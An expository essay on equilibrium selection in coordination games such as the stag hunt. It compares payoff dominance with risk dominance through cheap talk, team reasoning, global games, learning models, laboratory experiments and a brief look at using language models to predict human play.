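Baliga and Morris prove more generally that speakers cannot communicate anything when the listener has only two actions and every type of speaker has the same preference between them. With more actions, they find examples in which speakers communicate, though the result is fragile. The theorem gives Aumann's idea a solid basis, but in a different kind of game. Firm 2 must allow for a type of firm 1 that will certainly not invest, whereas all players of G(0) have the same payoffs and would choose a if sufficiently confident.

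For games like G(0), where everybody knows the payoffs, Baliga and Morris acknowledge that both experiments and evolutionary models seem to support Joseph Farrell's view that a promise only has to be self-committing to be credible. Farrell and Rabin see the force of Aumann's argument about the stag hunt, but they also suspect that talking will help a good deal in getting both players to hunt stag. In Aumann's game, each hunter gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits, and if only one hunts rabbits, that hunter gets 8 and the other gets 0. Farrell and Rabin point out that people start from the literal meaning of what they hear, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it, and that speakers seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should.

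Their other example is an invitation to collude. A firm that proposes joint output cuts to its rival wants the rival to cut even if it does not plan to cut its own output. The invitation is therefore not self-signalling, yet antitrust law discourages competitors from discussing prices, and Farrell and Rabin think that experiments and common sense generally support the law.

These are reasons to expect (a, a) from people who can talk, and they depend on how people use language. There is always an equilibrium in which listeners ignore everything they hear. To exclude it, Farrell and Rabin have to assume that listeners take meaningful statements seriously. Like payoff dominance, this assumption goes beyond standard rationality.

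Heller and Kuzmics (2020), in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, make such an assumption part of their solution concept. They call an equilibrium *communication-proof* if new opportunities to talk and renegotiate would not change it. In coordination games where each player privately knows which common outcome she prefers, players in a communication-proof equilibrium always coordinate, and they play the outcome they both prefer if there is one. They tell each other only which outcome they prefer, not how strongly. The difficulty in G(0) comes instead from the 3 that a player who chooses b receives when the other mistakenly trusts her.

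### Reasoning as a team

The fullest defence of payoff dominance comes from Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach, who developed theories of *team reasoning*. Its standard example is the Hi-Lo game:

| | Player 2 plays High | Player 2 plays Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

High seems the only sensible choice, and Gold and Colman report that virtually everyone chooses it in experiments. But a player who maximises her own expected payoff should choose High only if she has reason to expect the other player to choose it, and the other player is in the same position. Deriving that expectation from the players' rationality is circular.

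Gold and Colman reject the argument for High that treats the other player's two choices as equally likely, which makes High worth 1 and Low worth 1/2. The other player can reproduce this reasoning and would then choose High with certainty, contradicting the assumption. The same assumption would not support payoff dominance in G(0), where it makes a worth 2 and b worth 2.5.

Another attempt assumes that similar people will probably choose alike, so choosing High is a sign that the other player will too. In G(0), a player who reasons this way compares 4 with 2 and picks a. Gold and Colman note that most decision theorists regard this as a mistake, because it treats a correlation between the choices as if one caused the other. The same reasoning would also recommend cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

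In team reasoning, each player looks for the combination of strategies that is best for the pair and plays her part in it, instead of asking what she should do given her expectations about the other player. In Hi-Lo that combination is (High, High), and in G(0) it is (a, a). If both players know that they both reason this way, they coordinate, and neither has to derive her expectations from the other's expectations about her.

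Hi-Lo by itself does not favour payoff dominance over risk dominance, because both select High. Each player's deviation loss is 2 at (High, High) and 1 at (Low, Low). G(3) is the Hi-Lo game with b as High and a as Low. The example counts against a theory that does not choose between the equilibria, but to decide G(0) we need to know *why* High is right. The same reason supports a in G(0) if players choose High because it is best for the pair, but b if they choose it because it is less risky.

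Caring about the other player's payoff is not enough to turn individual reasoning into team reasoning. Gold and Colman show this by letting each player maximise a weighted average of both payoffs. In Hi-Lo the two payoffs are equal in every cell, so averaging them changes nothing and both equilibria remain. With equal weights in G(0), each player values (a, a) at 4, (b, b) at 2 and a mismatch at 1.5. Risk dominance now selects (a, a), since the deviation losses are 2.5 and 0.5, but (b, b) is still an equilibrium because a player who expects b should still choose b.

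What happens if a team reasoner is not sure that the other player is one? In Bacharach's theory, each player identifies with the group with some probability ω, and those who do so maximise the group's expected payoff. Take the sum of the payoffs in G(0) as the group's payoff, and suppose that everyone who does not identify with the group chooses b. If the team reasoners choose a, the expected total is

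8ω² + 3 · 2ω(1 − ω) + 4(1 − ω)²,

and if they choose b it is 4. Choosing a is better for the group if ω is above 1/3. At ω = 1/2, a team reasoner therefore chooses a, although it gives her an expected payoff of only 2 and she could get 2.5 from b. Bacharach accepts such sacrifices. Sugden does not, because in his theory people reason as a team only when they have assurance that the others will do so too. His version asks for exactly the trust that G(0) lacked in the first place.

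### Who is reasoning?

The main objection to team reasoning is that it replaces the individual players, whose rationality was in question, with the pair. The players of G(0) are two people with their own payoffs, and showing that a pair would choose (a, a) does not show that either person should reason as a member of the pair.

Gold and Colman, who defend team reasoning, agree that ordinary rationality can't close this gap, because a theory of how to achieve one's ends can't be applied until it is settled whose ends they are. The philosopher Susan Hurley held that a theory of rational choice should say which unit of agency to adopt, since an individual may recognise that a group can achieve outcomes she prefers. But that argument judges the group by the individual's goals, and a team reasoner might ask why those goals should take priority. Gold and Colman point out that standard theory itself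 treats a person as one agent over time, even though she makes decisions at different moments and may want different things at each. They conclude that any argument requiring people to identify with a group will have to be a moral one.

The choice of agent also explains why the two axioms conflict. Under best-reply invariance, a player ignores what she can't affect. Neither player of G(3) can affect her own fine, but a team that chooses for both can avoid the fines by choosing (b, b), so the fines are as relevant to the team as any other cost. So someone can accept the principle behind best-reply invariance and still endorse payoff dominance, provided that she applies the principle to the pair.

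However, team reasoning doesn't support payoff dominance as a requirement of rationality in every game. Bacharach thought that whether people identify with a group is a matter of psychology, and he expected games with a single best outcome to encourage them to do so. Sugden treats identifying with a group as a choice that rationality doesn't require. In later work he also counts mutually beneficial conventions as solutions even when they aren't the best available, so (Low, Low) can be a solution of Hi-Lo.

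### Harsanyi and Selten after the book

In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) replaced the earlier theory with one that measures how strong an incentive each player has to use any particular strategy. The new theory uses these measures to estimate the theoretical probability that each Nash equilibrium will emerge as the outcome, and it selects the most probable one, provided no other is equally probable. It no longer treats the players' payoffs at an equilibrium as a separate reason for choosing it. According to Gold and Colman, Harsanyi explains in a footnote that Aumann's argument had convinced him to abandon payoff dominance.

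The argument does not fully support his conclusion. Aumann showed that a promise to play a is uninformative in G(0), but in G(1.5) the promise is informative, and payoff dominance and risk dominance still select different equilibria. One could keep the axiom only for games in which a promise to play the better equilibrium would be believable. This rule would select (b, b) in G(0.9) and (a, a) in G(1.1), so raising the fine by 0.2 would raise each player's payoff from 2 to 2.9. It would switch back to (b, b) once the fine exceeded 2. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to drop payoff dominance altogether, but that reason is a preference for rules unaffected by such fines, not Aumann's point about talk.

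Selten also returned to the subject in 1995, with an axiomatic theory that measures risk dominance in *bipolar games*, where each player has two strategies and there are two strict equilibria with no strategy in common. He restricted the theory to games with linear incentives, meaning that a player's gain from one strategy over the other is linear in the probabilities of the other players' choices. This includes every 2×2 game with two strict equilibria on the diagonal but excludes the three-player stag hunt, because the gain from choosing *a* depends on the product of the other two players' probabilities.

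Van Damme finds Harsanyi and Selten's arguments for giving precedence to payoff dominance "not compelling". He adds that they admit this in their postscript, where they treat the axiom as an assumption about what it means to be rational.

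## Do models of noise and learning favour one side?

The derivation of risk dominance assumes best-reply invariance, so anyone who prefers payoff dominance can reject that assumption. But game theorists have also derived risk dominance from models that do not assume the axiom. In some, rational players see the payoffs with small errors. In others, a population of less sophisticated players learns from experience and occasionally makes mistakes.

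### Payoffs seen with small errors

In a *global game*, chance draws the payoffs from a range of possible games, and each player observes the result with a small error. Van Damme works through a stag hunt whose payoffs depend on a number x:

| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays a** | 4, 4 | 0, x + 1 |
| **Player 1 plays b** | x + 1, 0 | x, x |

When x is 2, this is G(0). The players know that x is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 4. Each observes x plus an error, equally likely to lie anywhere between −ε and ε and independent of the other player's error. If x is below 0, a is better whatever the other player does, and if x is above 3, b is. In between, (a, a) and (b, b) are both strict equilibria, and (a, a) is always better for both players.

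Suppose player 1 observes y and thinks player 2 will choose a with probability p. Her best estimate of x is y, so she expects a payoff of 4p from a and y + p from b. She prefers a exactly when y is below 3p.

If y is below 0, she chooses a whatever she expects. If she observes exactly 0, player 2's observation is equally likely to be lower or higher than hers, and if it is lower he chooses a. So p is at least 1/2, and a is better for her by at least 1.5. She must therefore choose a at observations slightly above 0 too. Player 2 can work this out, which gives him a reason to choose a at observations slightly higher still. With ε = 0.1, the boundary below which both players must choose a moves from 0 to 0.14, then to 0.26 and 0.36, and so on.

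A player at the boundary always assigns probability 1/2 to the other being below it, so the process continues until y = 3 × 1/2 = 3/2. The same argument works from above. Everyone chooses b above 3, so a player who observes exactly 3 thinks p is at most 1/2 and prefers b, and this boundary also moves down to 3/2. Repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies thus leaves only one way to play, which is to choose a below 3/2 and b above it. When the players observe 2, they choose b, although both know that (a, a) would give them 4.

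Risk dominance gives the same threshold. Each player's deviation loss is 4 − (x + 1) = 3 − x at (a, a) and x at (b, b), so (a, a) risk-dominates (b, b) exactly when x is below 3/2.

In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) prove that in 2×2 games, eliminating dominated strategies leads players to the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors in their observations of the payoffs vanish. In their paper on stag hunts, they add that this result holds there however the payoff parameter x and the errors are distributed, and whichever payoffs are uncertain, provided that players initially think games with a dominant strategy are possible.

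Games with x above 3 affect what happens at 2 through the players' beliefs about each other's observations. Suppose ε is 0.01 and player 1 observes 2. She knows that x is between 1.99 and 2.01, and therefore that b is not dominant. But player 2 may have observed 2.02, in which case he thinks she may have observed 2.04, and so on, reaching 3 after 50 steps. Both players know that b is not dominant, and each knows that the other knows it, but it is not common knowledge.

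Van Damme and Carlsson do not assume best-reply invariance, but their result satisfies it because they assume that each player maximises her own expected payoff given what she expects of the other. For example, fining a player an amount that depends only on the other's choice would leave the switching point at 3/2. A defender of team reasoning rejects the assumption about maximising, so this argument will not persuade her.

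### Errors about the fine itself

We can also use noise to test the two axioms directly. Suppose the players of G(c) know every payoff except the fine c, which each observes with a small error. The advantage of a over b is 3p − 2 whatever the fine is, so neither strategy is dominant and eliminating dominated strategies removes nothing. Always choosing a and always choosing b are both equilibria.

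A payoff-dominant rule would have the players choose a if the fine is below 2 and b if it is above 2. Suppose again that ε = 0.1, and that player 1 observes 1.99. The probability that player 2 has observed less than 2 is only about 0.55, and player 1 needs a probability of 2/3 to choose a. She therefore does better to break the rule and choose b, as does anyone who observes a fine between about 1.96 and 2. If both players expect this, the boundary falls to about 1.96, and players who observe a fine just below it also do better to choose b. The boundary keeps moving down in this way until nobody chooses a.

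So players who see the fine imprecisely can't follow payoff dominance from game to game, however small their errors are, but they can follow any rule that ignores the fine. This gives best-reply invariance some support that does not depend on a view about which facts are relevant to a rational player. It does not favour risk dominance, because players can also follow a rule that always selects (a, a). If somebody announces the exact fine to both players, they can follow payoff dominance too.

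### Other kinds of noise

The errors in these models concern something the players have in common. Van Damme and Carlsson also consider shocks that affect each player separately, as when a hare runs past one hunter and not the others. Suppose that in G(0) each player has a small independent probability δ of finding b better whatever the other does. If the other player chooses a unless she has such a shock, a player without one expects a with probability 1 − δ, so she should choose a as long as δ is no more than 1/3. Equilibria close to (a, a) and (b, b) both exist, and both remain as δ shrinks to zero.

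This is a case of Harsanyi's 1973 theorem that slight independent shocks to payoffs allow players to approximate every equilibrium of almost any game. Van Damme and Carlsson think that the appropriate kind of noise depends on the situation. Two firms estimating the size of the same market make errors about a common quantity, while two firms uncertain about each other's costs are closer to the case of the hares.

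Public information also weakens the result. Suppose the players hear a forecast of x that is much more accurate than their own observations. If the forecast is 2, both players' estimates stay close to 2 whatever they observe themselves. Neither player is then likely to think that x may be above 3, or that the other thinks so, and the chain of reasoning from the dominance region does little to determine their choices. It is again sensible for each player to choose the action they expect the other to choose.

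Economists have applied global games to bank runs and currency crises. Whether these games have a unique equilibrium depends on how precise private information is compared with public information, and market prices can themselves serve as public information. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, list this dependence among the main criticisms of the approach. They also note that it is often unclear what the noisy signals correspond to in real life, which makes it difficult to argue about their precision.

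### More than two players

Van Damme and Carlsson extend the analysis to the earlier n-player stag hunt, where a yields 1 only if everyone chooses it and b always yields s. Each player now observes s with a small error.

When a player's observation is exactly at the switching point, the others all choose a only if their observations are all lower than hers. All n errors come from the same distribution, so hers is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, and the probability that it is the largest is 1/n. Choosing a is therefore worth 1/n to her and choosing b is worth s, so the players choose a when s is below 1/n.

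Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance selects the stag hunt when (1 − s)ⁿ⁻¹ > s, where n is the number of players and s is what each can get alone. With two players, both this test and the noisy model select the stag hunt when s is below 1/2. With more players, the threshold is lower in the noisy model. It is about 0.33 rather than 0.38 with three players, 0.10 rather than 0.18 with ten, and 0.01 rather than 0.034 with a hundred. If three players could each get 1 together or 0.35 alone, risk dominance would select the stag hunt, while slightly noisy payoffs would lead everyone to stay out.

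The tests differ because Harsanyi and Selten treat the other players' choices as independent, whereas in the noisy model they are correlated, since everyone observes the same s. This correlation need not favour staying out. Suppose that in a three-player game a lone hunter gets nothing, two hunters get 0.6 each, and three get 1 each. A player at the switching point thinks that if she hunts, the total number of hunters is equally likely to be one, two or three, so hunting is worth (0 + 0.6 + 1)/3, or about 0.533. Harsanyi and Selten's threshold is slightly lower here, at about 0.525.

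Ten hunters who each have an independent 1 per cent chance of meeting a hare can sustain the hunt in equilibrium when s is at most 0.99⁹, or about 0.91. If s is instead the same for all of them and each observes it with error, the limit is 0.10.

Best-reply invariance can't settle which of these tests is right, because opponent-dependent shifts affect none of them.

Van Damme points out that the noisy solution of the stag hunt also maximises the game's *potential*. An exact potential assigns a number to every outcome so that, whenever one player alone switches strategy, the number changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. If k of the n hunters choose a, the potential in the all-or-nothing version is −ks for k below n, and 1 − ns when everyone chooses a. The potential is highest when everyone chooses a if 1 − ns is positive, that is, if s < 1/n.

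G(0) also has a potential, with the value 1 at (a, a), 2 at (b, b) and 0 when the players choose different actions. Every G(c) has the same potential, because a potential depends only on how a player's payoff changes when that player alone switches action. Maximising it therefore selects (b, b) in every G(c), which is consistent with best-reply invariance. But many games have no exact potential, and players have no reason to care about the potential itself. In G(0) it is highest at the equilibrium that gives each player 2, although the other equilibrium gives each player 4.

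Frankel, Morris and Pauzner studied games with any number of players and actions in which a player has more reason to raise her action when others raise theirs. As the noise vanishes, only one combination of strategies survives the elimination of dominated strategies. But unless the payoffs meet further conditions, which one survives may depend on the fine details of the noise. When it does, the approach can't provide the kind of theory Harsanyi and Selten wanted, in which the solution depends only on the game.

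### Populations that learn and make mistakes

Models of learning drop the assumption that players reason their way to an equilibrium. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, consider a finite population in which a strategy spreads when it is doing better than the alternatives. In every period, some players may also mutate, meaning that they change strategy at random.

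Suppose 300 players each play G(0) against all the others. Choosing a does better than choosing b if more than about 200 of them choose a. If everyone chooses a, the population moves to b only after about 100 players switch by mistake in the same period. If everyone chooses b, the population moves to a only after about 200 do. When mistakes are independent and each has a small probability μ, the chance of leaving a is of the order of μ¹⁰⁰ and the chance of leaving b is of the order of μ²⁰⁰. As μ shrinks, the population spends almost all its time at b.

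An outcome is *stochastically stable* if it still occurs a positive share of the time in this limit. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) reports that a model by H. Peyton Young, also from 1993, leads to the same conclusion for 2×2 games with two strict equilibria. Young's players know only some of what others did in the past and choose the best reply to it, but they occasionally make mistakes.

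Risk dominance appears in both models because the players respond only to best replies. In a large population, players choosing a and players choosing b face almost the same mix of opponents, so a fine that depends on the opponents' choices lowers both groups' earnings almost equally. The critical numbers therefore stay near 100 and 200 for every moderate fine. Since best-reply invariance is built into how the players learn, the models can't provide independent evidence for it.

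The limit can also take a very long time to matter. If each of the 300 players makes a mistake once in a hundred periods, the probability of 100 mistakes in the same period is below 10⁻¹¹⁹. A population that started at a would stay there for any practical length of time. Glenn Ellison noted this problem in 1993, and he and others later found that the wait is shorter when the population can move between conventions through a series of small steps.

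Another weakness is that the selected equilibrium depends on the mistake rates. Bergin and Lipman proved in 1996, as *Coalitional stochastic stability* recounts, that suitable mistake rates can select any state that is stable in the process without mistakes. Suppose players make mistakes with probability μ when everyone chooses b but only μ³ when everyone chooses a. Leaving a then has a probability of the order of μ³⁰⁰, against μ²⁰⁰ for leaving b, so the population spends most of its time at a.

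Whether such rates are plausible depends on what makes people careful. If players are more careful when they are doing well, they make fewer mistakes at (a, a), where they get 4, than at (b, b), where they get 2. If they are more careful when a mistake loses them more, they make fewer mistakes at (b, b), where a deviation loses 2, than at (a, a), where it loses 1. The first assumption makes mistake rates depend on payoff levels, while the second makes them depend only on deviation losses.

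### Imitating whoever did best

Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, instead match each player with a randomly chosen opponent and let the population adjust according to the average payoff that each strategy actually earned. In symmetric 2×2 coordination games, the long-run outcome is then the payoff-dominant equilibrium, even where the other equilibrium is risk-dominant, and the population reaches it relatively fast.

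Suppose the 300 players meet in pairs, and everyone then adopts the strategy with the higher average payoff. If all of them choose b, they get 2 each. If two players switch to a by mistake and happen to meet each other, they get 4 while everyone else gets 2, and the whole population moves to a. The population needs far more mistakes to leave a. Even if every player who switches to b meets someone on a and gets 3, the average payoff of a stays above 3 as long as fewer than 60 players have switched.

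Fines change the outcome of this process. In G(3), players get 1 when everyone chooses a and 2 when everyone chooses b, so if two players switch to b and meet each other, the rest now imitate them. G(0) and G(3) have the same best replies, but imitation leads to (a, a) in G(0) and (b, b) in G(3), the equilibria that payoff dominance selects.

This result does not justify payoff dominance for rational players. When two players on a earn 4 and the other 298 choose b, a player who copies the two on her own has only 2 chances in 299 of meeting one of them next time. Her expected payoff is about 0.03 from a and about 2 from b. Copying benefits the players only because they all do it at the same time. Like team reasoning, imitation moves the group to a better outcome even though no individual has a reason to move first, but the imitators do not intend that outcome.

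The result also depends on which limit one takes first. *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* finds that the long-run outcome depends on both the size of the population and the rate of mutation. If 1 per cent of a population of 30,000 switch from b to a by mistake while everyone else stays on b, those 300 players meet one another about 1 per cent of the time and earn about 0.04 on average. Lucky meetings no longer matter, and the players' actual earnings are close to what a best-reply calculation would give.

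Pradelski and Young (2011) show that learning can reach efficient outcomes without imitation. Under their rule, a player does not react directly to anyone else's actions or payoffs. In almost all games with at least one pure equilibrium, the rule selects the pure equilibrium with the largest sum of payoffs. An equilibrium that is better for everyone also has a larger sum, so the rule agrees with payoff dominance. But because its selection depends on the sum of different players' payoffs, it violates both isomorphism invariance and best-reply invariance.

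### Using these models to choose a rule

The learning models belong to the mass-action interpretation of equilibrium, in which players learn from experience and so need no selection rule. Two strangers who will play G(0) once have no such experience. A theorist might still want the rule for strangers to agree with the outcome that a population would learn. But she would first have to decide whether people learn by best reply or by imitation, and that choice already decides between the two axioms.

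The model with noisy payoffs bears more directly on the question, since its players are rational and play once. An advocate of payoff dominance can still accept its result, because the noisy game has only one equilibrium and so leaves nothing for her axiom to choose between. She disagrees only about the exact game G(0), where she selects (a, a), although arbitrarily small errors would lead the same players to (b, b). This jump is awkward for anyone who regards exact payoffs as an idealisation, but less so where the payoffs really are public, as when both players read them from the same table.

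The model also assumes highly rational players. Van Damme and Carlsson acknowledge that Rousseau's hunters are much less rational, since they chase any passing hare without thinking of the others. With ε = 0.1, a player who observes 2 can rule out a only after 14 rounds of elimination beyond the first, and smaller errors require more rounds. If she trusts the other player to carry out just three of these further rounds, she can infer that he will choose a if he observes less than 0.36 and b if he observes more than 2.64, which does not help her choose at 2.

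## Does observed behaviour respect best-reply invariance?

In several experiments, people chose differently in stag hunts that had the same best replies but different payoffs. These differences in choices usually grew as people gained experience. Most other stag-hunt experiments can't test best-reply invariance, because they change the players' best-reply thresholds along with the payoffs.

### Three stag hunts with one threshold

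The best-known test is by Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*. Their three games are symmetric, so the table gives one player's payoffs:

| Incentive | Both play a | Only this player plays a | Only the other plays a | Both play b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 45 | 0 | 35 | 40 |
| Medium | 45 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
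| Weak | 45 | 0 | 42 | 12 |

The deviation losses at (a, a) and (b, b) are 10 and 40 in the first game, 5 and 20 in the second, and 3 and 12 in the third. In all three, a player should choose a only if they are at least 80 per cent sure that the other will. We can turn the second game into the first by doubling its payoffs and then subtracting 45 whenever the other player chooses a.

The games differ in how much a player loses by making the wrong choice. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose a or b loses 15 by choosing a in the strong game, 7.5 in the medium game and 4.5 in the weak one. A game's *optimisation premium* is the sum of its two deviation losses, which is 50 in the strong game, 25 in the medium game and 15 in the weak one.

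In each game, 64 people played 75 rounds in groups of eight, with random rematching after every round. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, re-analysed the choices together with those from seven other experiments. In the first round, 53 per cent chose *a* in the strong game and 70 per cent in the medium game. Silva (2024), in *Coordination in stag hunt games*, gives an average of 62.5 per cent over the three games, which implies about 64 per cent in the weak game. These shares don't rise or fall steadily with the premium, and the 11-point difference between the strong and weak games could be due to chance.

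By the eighth round, 31 per cent of people still chose a in the strong game, 55 per cent in the medium game and 71 per cent in the weak game. The weak game's figure also includes 64 people who played it in a later experiment. Over all three games, the share choosing a fell to 24 per cent in the last round. Groups playing the same game also differed widely. In the eighth round of the medium game, a was chosen by one person in eight in one group and seven in eight in another.

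In every game, the initial share choosing a was below the 80 per cent needed to make a worthwhile. People therefore had a reason to switch to b, and the reason was stronger where a wrong choice lost them more. People may learn more slowly when mistakes lose them less, which would explain the later differences without any disagreement about which equilibrium is right. Best-reply invariance is an axiom about players who reason their way to a choice, so the first round is a better test of it, and the first-round evidence against it is weak.

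The experiment doesn't favour payoff dominance either. In all three games, (a, a) is better for both players and (b, b) is risk-dominant, so neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance predicts a difference between the games.

### A bonus that neither player controls

The strong and weak games differ in the cost of mistakes, but also in how much each player gains by moving from (b, b) to (a, a), which is only 5 in the strong game and 33 in the weak one. Dubois, Willinger and Nguyen Van tried to separate these two effects in *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*. They used a *riskiness ratio*, the gap between the two possible payoffs from b divided by the gap between the two possible payoffs from a. The ratio is 5/45 in the strong game, 20/45 in the middle one and 30/45 in the weak one, so it falls as the optimisation premium rises.

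Their three games again have a threshold of 80 per cent. The parameters that Dal Bó and colleagues list show that one is the weak game in different units. The other two are the same game in two different units, with payoffs in the ratio 20, 0, 17 and 12, in the table's order. Subtracting 25 from the weak game's payoffs whenever the other player chooses a gives these numbers. The deviation losses stay at 3 and 12, but the riskiness ratio falls from 2/3 to 1/4.

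Dubois and colleagues found that lowering the ratio while holding the premium constant sharply increased the frequency of b. Raising the premium while holding the ratio constant did not change how often people chose each action. The games in the first comparison differ by an opponent-dependent shift, and those in the second differ only in scale. People's choices therefore satisfied the part of isomorphism invariance that concerns units, but violated best-reply invariance. The violation seems to have begun early, since the first-round averages in Silva and in Dal Bó and colleagues imply that about 86 per cent chose a in the weak game, against 72 per cent in the other two.

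An experiment by Ryan Kendall, which Silva discusses, comes even closer to the family G(c). In the next table, each payoff is the amount above the lowest payoff in that game:

| Gain from (a, a) | Both play a | Only this player plays a | Only the other plays a | Both play b | Chose a in round 1 | Chose a in round 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 14 | 0 | 3 | 13 | 64% | 50% |
| Large | 84 | 0 | 73 | 13 | 81% | 88% |

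The second game adds a bonus of 70 whenever the other player chooses a. The deviation losses are 11 and 13 in both games, so the threshold is 13/24, or about 54 per cent. The 17-point gap between the games in the first round can't come from experience, and with 64 people in each game it is larger than chance would usually produce. The later figures are less certain because people in the same group influence one another and there were only four groups per game. By round 75 of the first game, everyone in one group chose a, almost everyone in another chose b, and the other two groups were split.

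Kendall and Silva disagree about why the bonus matters. Kendall attributes its effect to how much a player benefits, on average, when the other player chooses a. Silva thinks people respond to the difference between the payoffs at the two equilibria. These two games can't settle the question, because the bonus raises both quantities. Using data from ten experiments with 33 games and more than 2,500 people, Silva finds that his own criterion significantly predicts choices, while Kendall's measure does not.

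His criterion, *relative salience*, compares a's higher payoff with b's lower risk. In symmetric games it favours a when the gain from moving to (a, a) exceeds the deviation loss at (b, b) minus the deviation loss at (a, a). In G(c), the gain is 2 − c and the difference between the losses is 1, so the criterion favours a when the fine is below 1 and b when it is above 1. It therefore violates best-reply invariance. It also violates payoff dominance for fines between 1 and 2, where (a, a) is still better for both players. It describes behaviour in Silva's data better than risk dominance does, especially in later rounds.

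### When a constant matters

Adding the same constant to all of a player's payoffs is a positive linear transformation, which even Harsanyi and Selten's solution ignores. Rydval and Ortmann, in *Loss Avoidance as Selection Principle*, tested whether people ignore it when it turns gains into losses. Their subjects, who had not studied game theory, chose between a and b in several stag hunts on a single sheet of paper. The payoffs were in Czech koruna, at about 30 to the dollar:

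| Game | Both play a | Only this player plays a | This player plays b | Share choosing a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 10 | 50 | 48.0% |
| Minus 60 | 20 | −50 | −10 | 58.2% |
| Times 3 | 240 | 30 | 150 | 47.5% |
| Times 3, minus 180 | 60 | −150 | −30 | 47.5% |

The threshold is 4/7 in all four games. Tripling the payoffs made almost no difference, but subtracting 60 raised the share choosing a by about 10 percentage points, a statistically significant change. In that game b guarantees a loss, and Rydval and Ortmann attribute the change to *loss avoidance*, meaning that people avoid a strategy that is sure to lose money if another might earn some, and expect others to do the same. Subtracting 180 from the tripled payoffs had no such effect. Rydval and Ortmann suggest that the possible loss of 150 from a deterred as many people from choosing it as the guaranteed loss of 30 from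 b pushed towards it.

In any pair of games that Rydval and Ortmann compared, about 70 per cent of subjects made the same choice in both. Between the original game and the version with 60 subtracted, 19 per cent switched from b to a and 9 per cent from a to b, so the overall difference comes from a minority. The losses were also only partly real. The experimenters paid only about 15 per cent of the pairs of subjects, drawn at random. Those subjects received an initial endowment plus their payoffs from one randomly chosen game. Two people ended up owing money, but one never came for his prize, and the experimenters let the other decide whether to pay.

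Feltovich, Iwasaki and Oda (2010), in *Payoff levels, loss avoidance, and equilibrium selection in the Stag Hunt*, ran a related experiment with three stag hunts whose payoffs differ only by a constant. Behaviour in the three games was hard to tell apart in the first round, but differences grew over time, and the significant ones were in the direction that loss avoidance predicts. Feltovich and colleagues point out that adding a constant cannot matter in theory when payoffs are expected utilities, but whether it matters when payoffs are amounts of money is an empirical question.

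Adding a constant to payoffs changes how people play, which violates isomorphism invariance. Someone who accepts that axiom anyway can't reject best-reply invariance merely because people also react to a bonus. She needs a reason to think that the bonus changes their beliefs about each other and not just how they value the money.

### How often people reach the better equilibrium

Dal Bó and colleagues also ran a new experiment in which 70 people played sixteen stag hunts at once on the same screen, for fifteen rounds, never meeting the same partner twice. In every game, both players got 90 if both chose a and 60 if both chose b. Depending on the game, a player who chose a alone got between 10 and 40, and one who chose b alone got between 25 and 85. The experiment covers an unusually wide range of games, but it does not test best-reply invariance because no two of the games have the same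 threshold.

In the eight games where (b, b) was risk-dominant, an average of 48 per cent of people chose a in the first round and 22 per cent in the last. If partners' choices were independent, about 23 per cent of pairs would have reached (a, a) in the first round and 7 per cent in the last. In the other eight games, where (a, a) was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, the average share choosing a rose from 74 to 80 per cent.

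Risk dominance did not determine the outcome by itself. In one game where (a, a) was risk-dominant, only 40 per cent chose a in the last round, compared with 50 per cent in a game where (a, a) was not. In earlier experiments, some groups always reached (a, a) in the eighth round although (b, b) was risk-dominant. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* describes a laboratory game in which only half of the subjects chose the strategy of an equilibrium that was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

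One of the sixteen games is G(0.8) in other units, and 44 per cent of its players chose a in the first round and 10 per cent in the last. Dal Bó and colleagues' data from earlier experiments include a 1995 game that is G(−3) in other units, in which each player receives a bonus of 3 whenever the other chooses a. In that game, 90 per cent chose a in both the first and the eighth round. Both games have a threshold of 2/3, so someone who doubts best-reply invariance would expect this difference. But only ten people played the older game, and they played it on its own.

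Dal Bó and colleagues took a game with a threshold of about 0.62, in which only 20 per cent of subjects were choosing a by the last of the fifteen rounds, and gave it to new subjects as their only game. The share choosing a was higher from the start and rose to a high level, although neither best replies nor payoffs had changed. The same table of payoffs can therefore lead to very different behaviour depending on what else people are doing. A more complicated version with three additional actions gave similar results.

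### Language models in strategic games

Some researchers now use language models to predict how people will play. Manning and Horton (*General Social Agents*, 2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, instructions describing different degrees of strategic reasoning. They chose the mixture of instructions that best matched people's behaviour in a game where each player requests an amount of money and earns a bonus for requesting exactly one unit less than the other.

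Manning and Horton then constructed 883,320 new games by varying the possible requests, the bonus and how the money is allocated. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one game each. On average, the instructed models assigned 1.54 times more probability to the actions people took than the same models did without those instructions, and 1.38 times more than a symmetric Nash equilibrium calculated for each game.

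This study provides no evidence about whether language models satisfy best-reply invariance. Its games are a random sample of a large population rather than pairs that share a best-reply correspondence, and it measures success in predicting people, not consistency across equivalent games. A direct test would present a model with G(c) at many values of c and check whether it chooses a equally often at each, as the axiom requires.

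In such a test, a model that learned from people or was fitted to their choices might respond to the fine because people do. Its response would then be evidence about the data, but not about whether a player who ignores the fine would do better.

### Are the payoffs what the players want?

The experiments fix amounts of money, while the axiom concerns payoffs that include everything a player cares about. Suppose a player in Kendall's games values each unit the other player earns at a tenth of a unit of her own. She can then no longer ignore the bonus of 70, because her choice determines whether the other player gets it.

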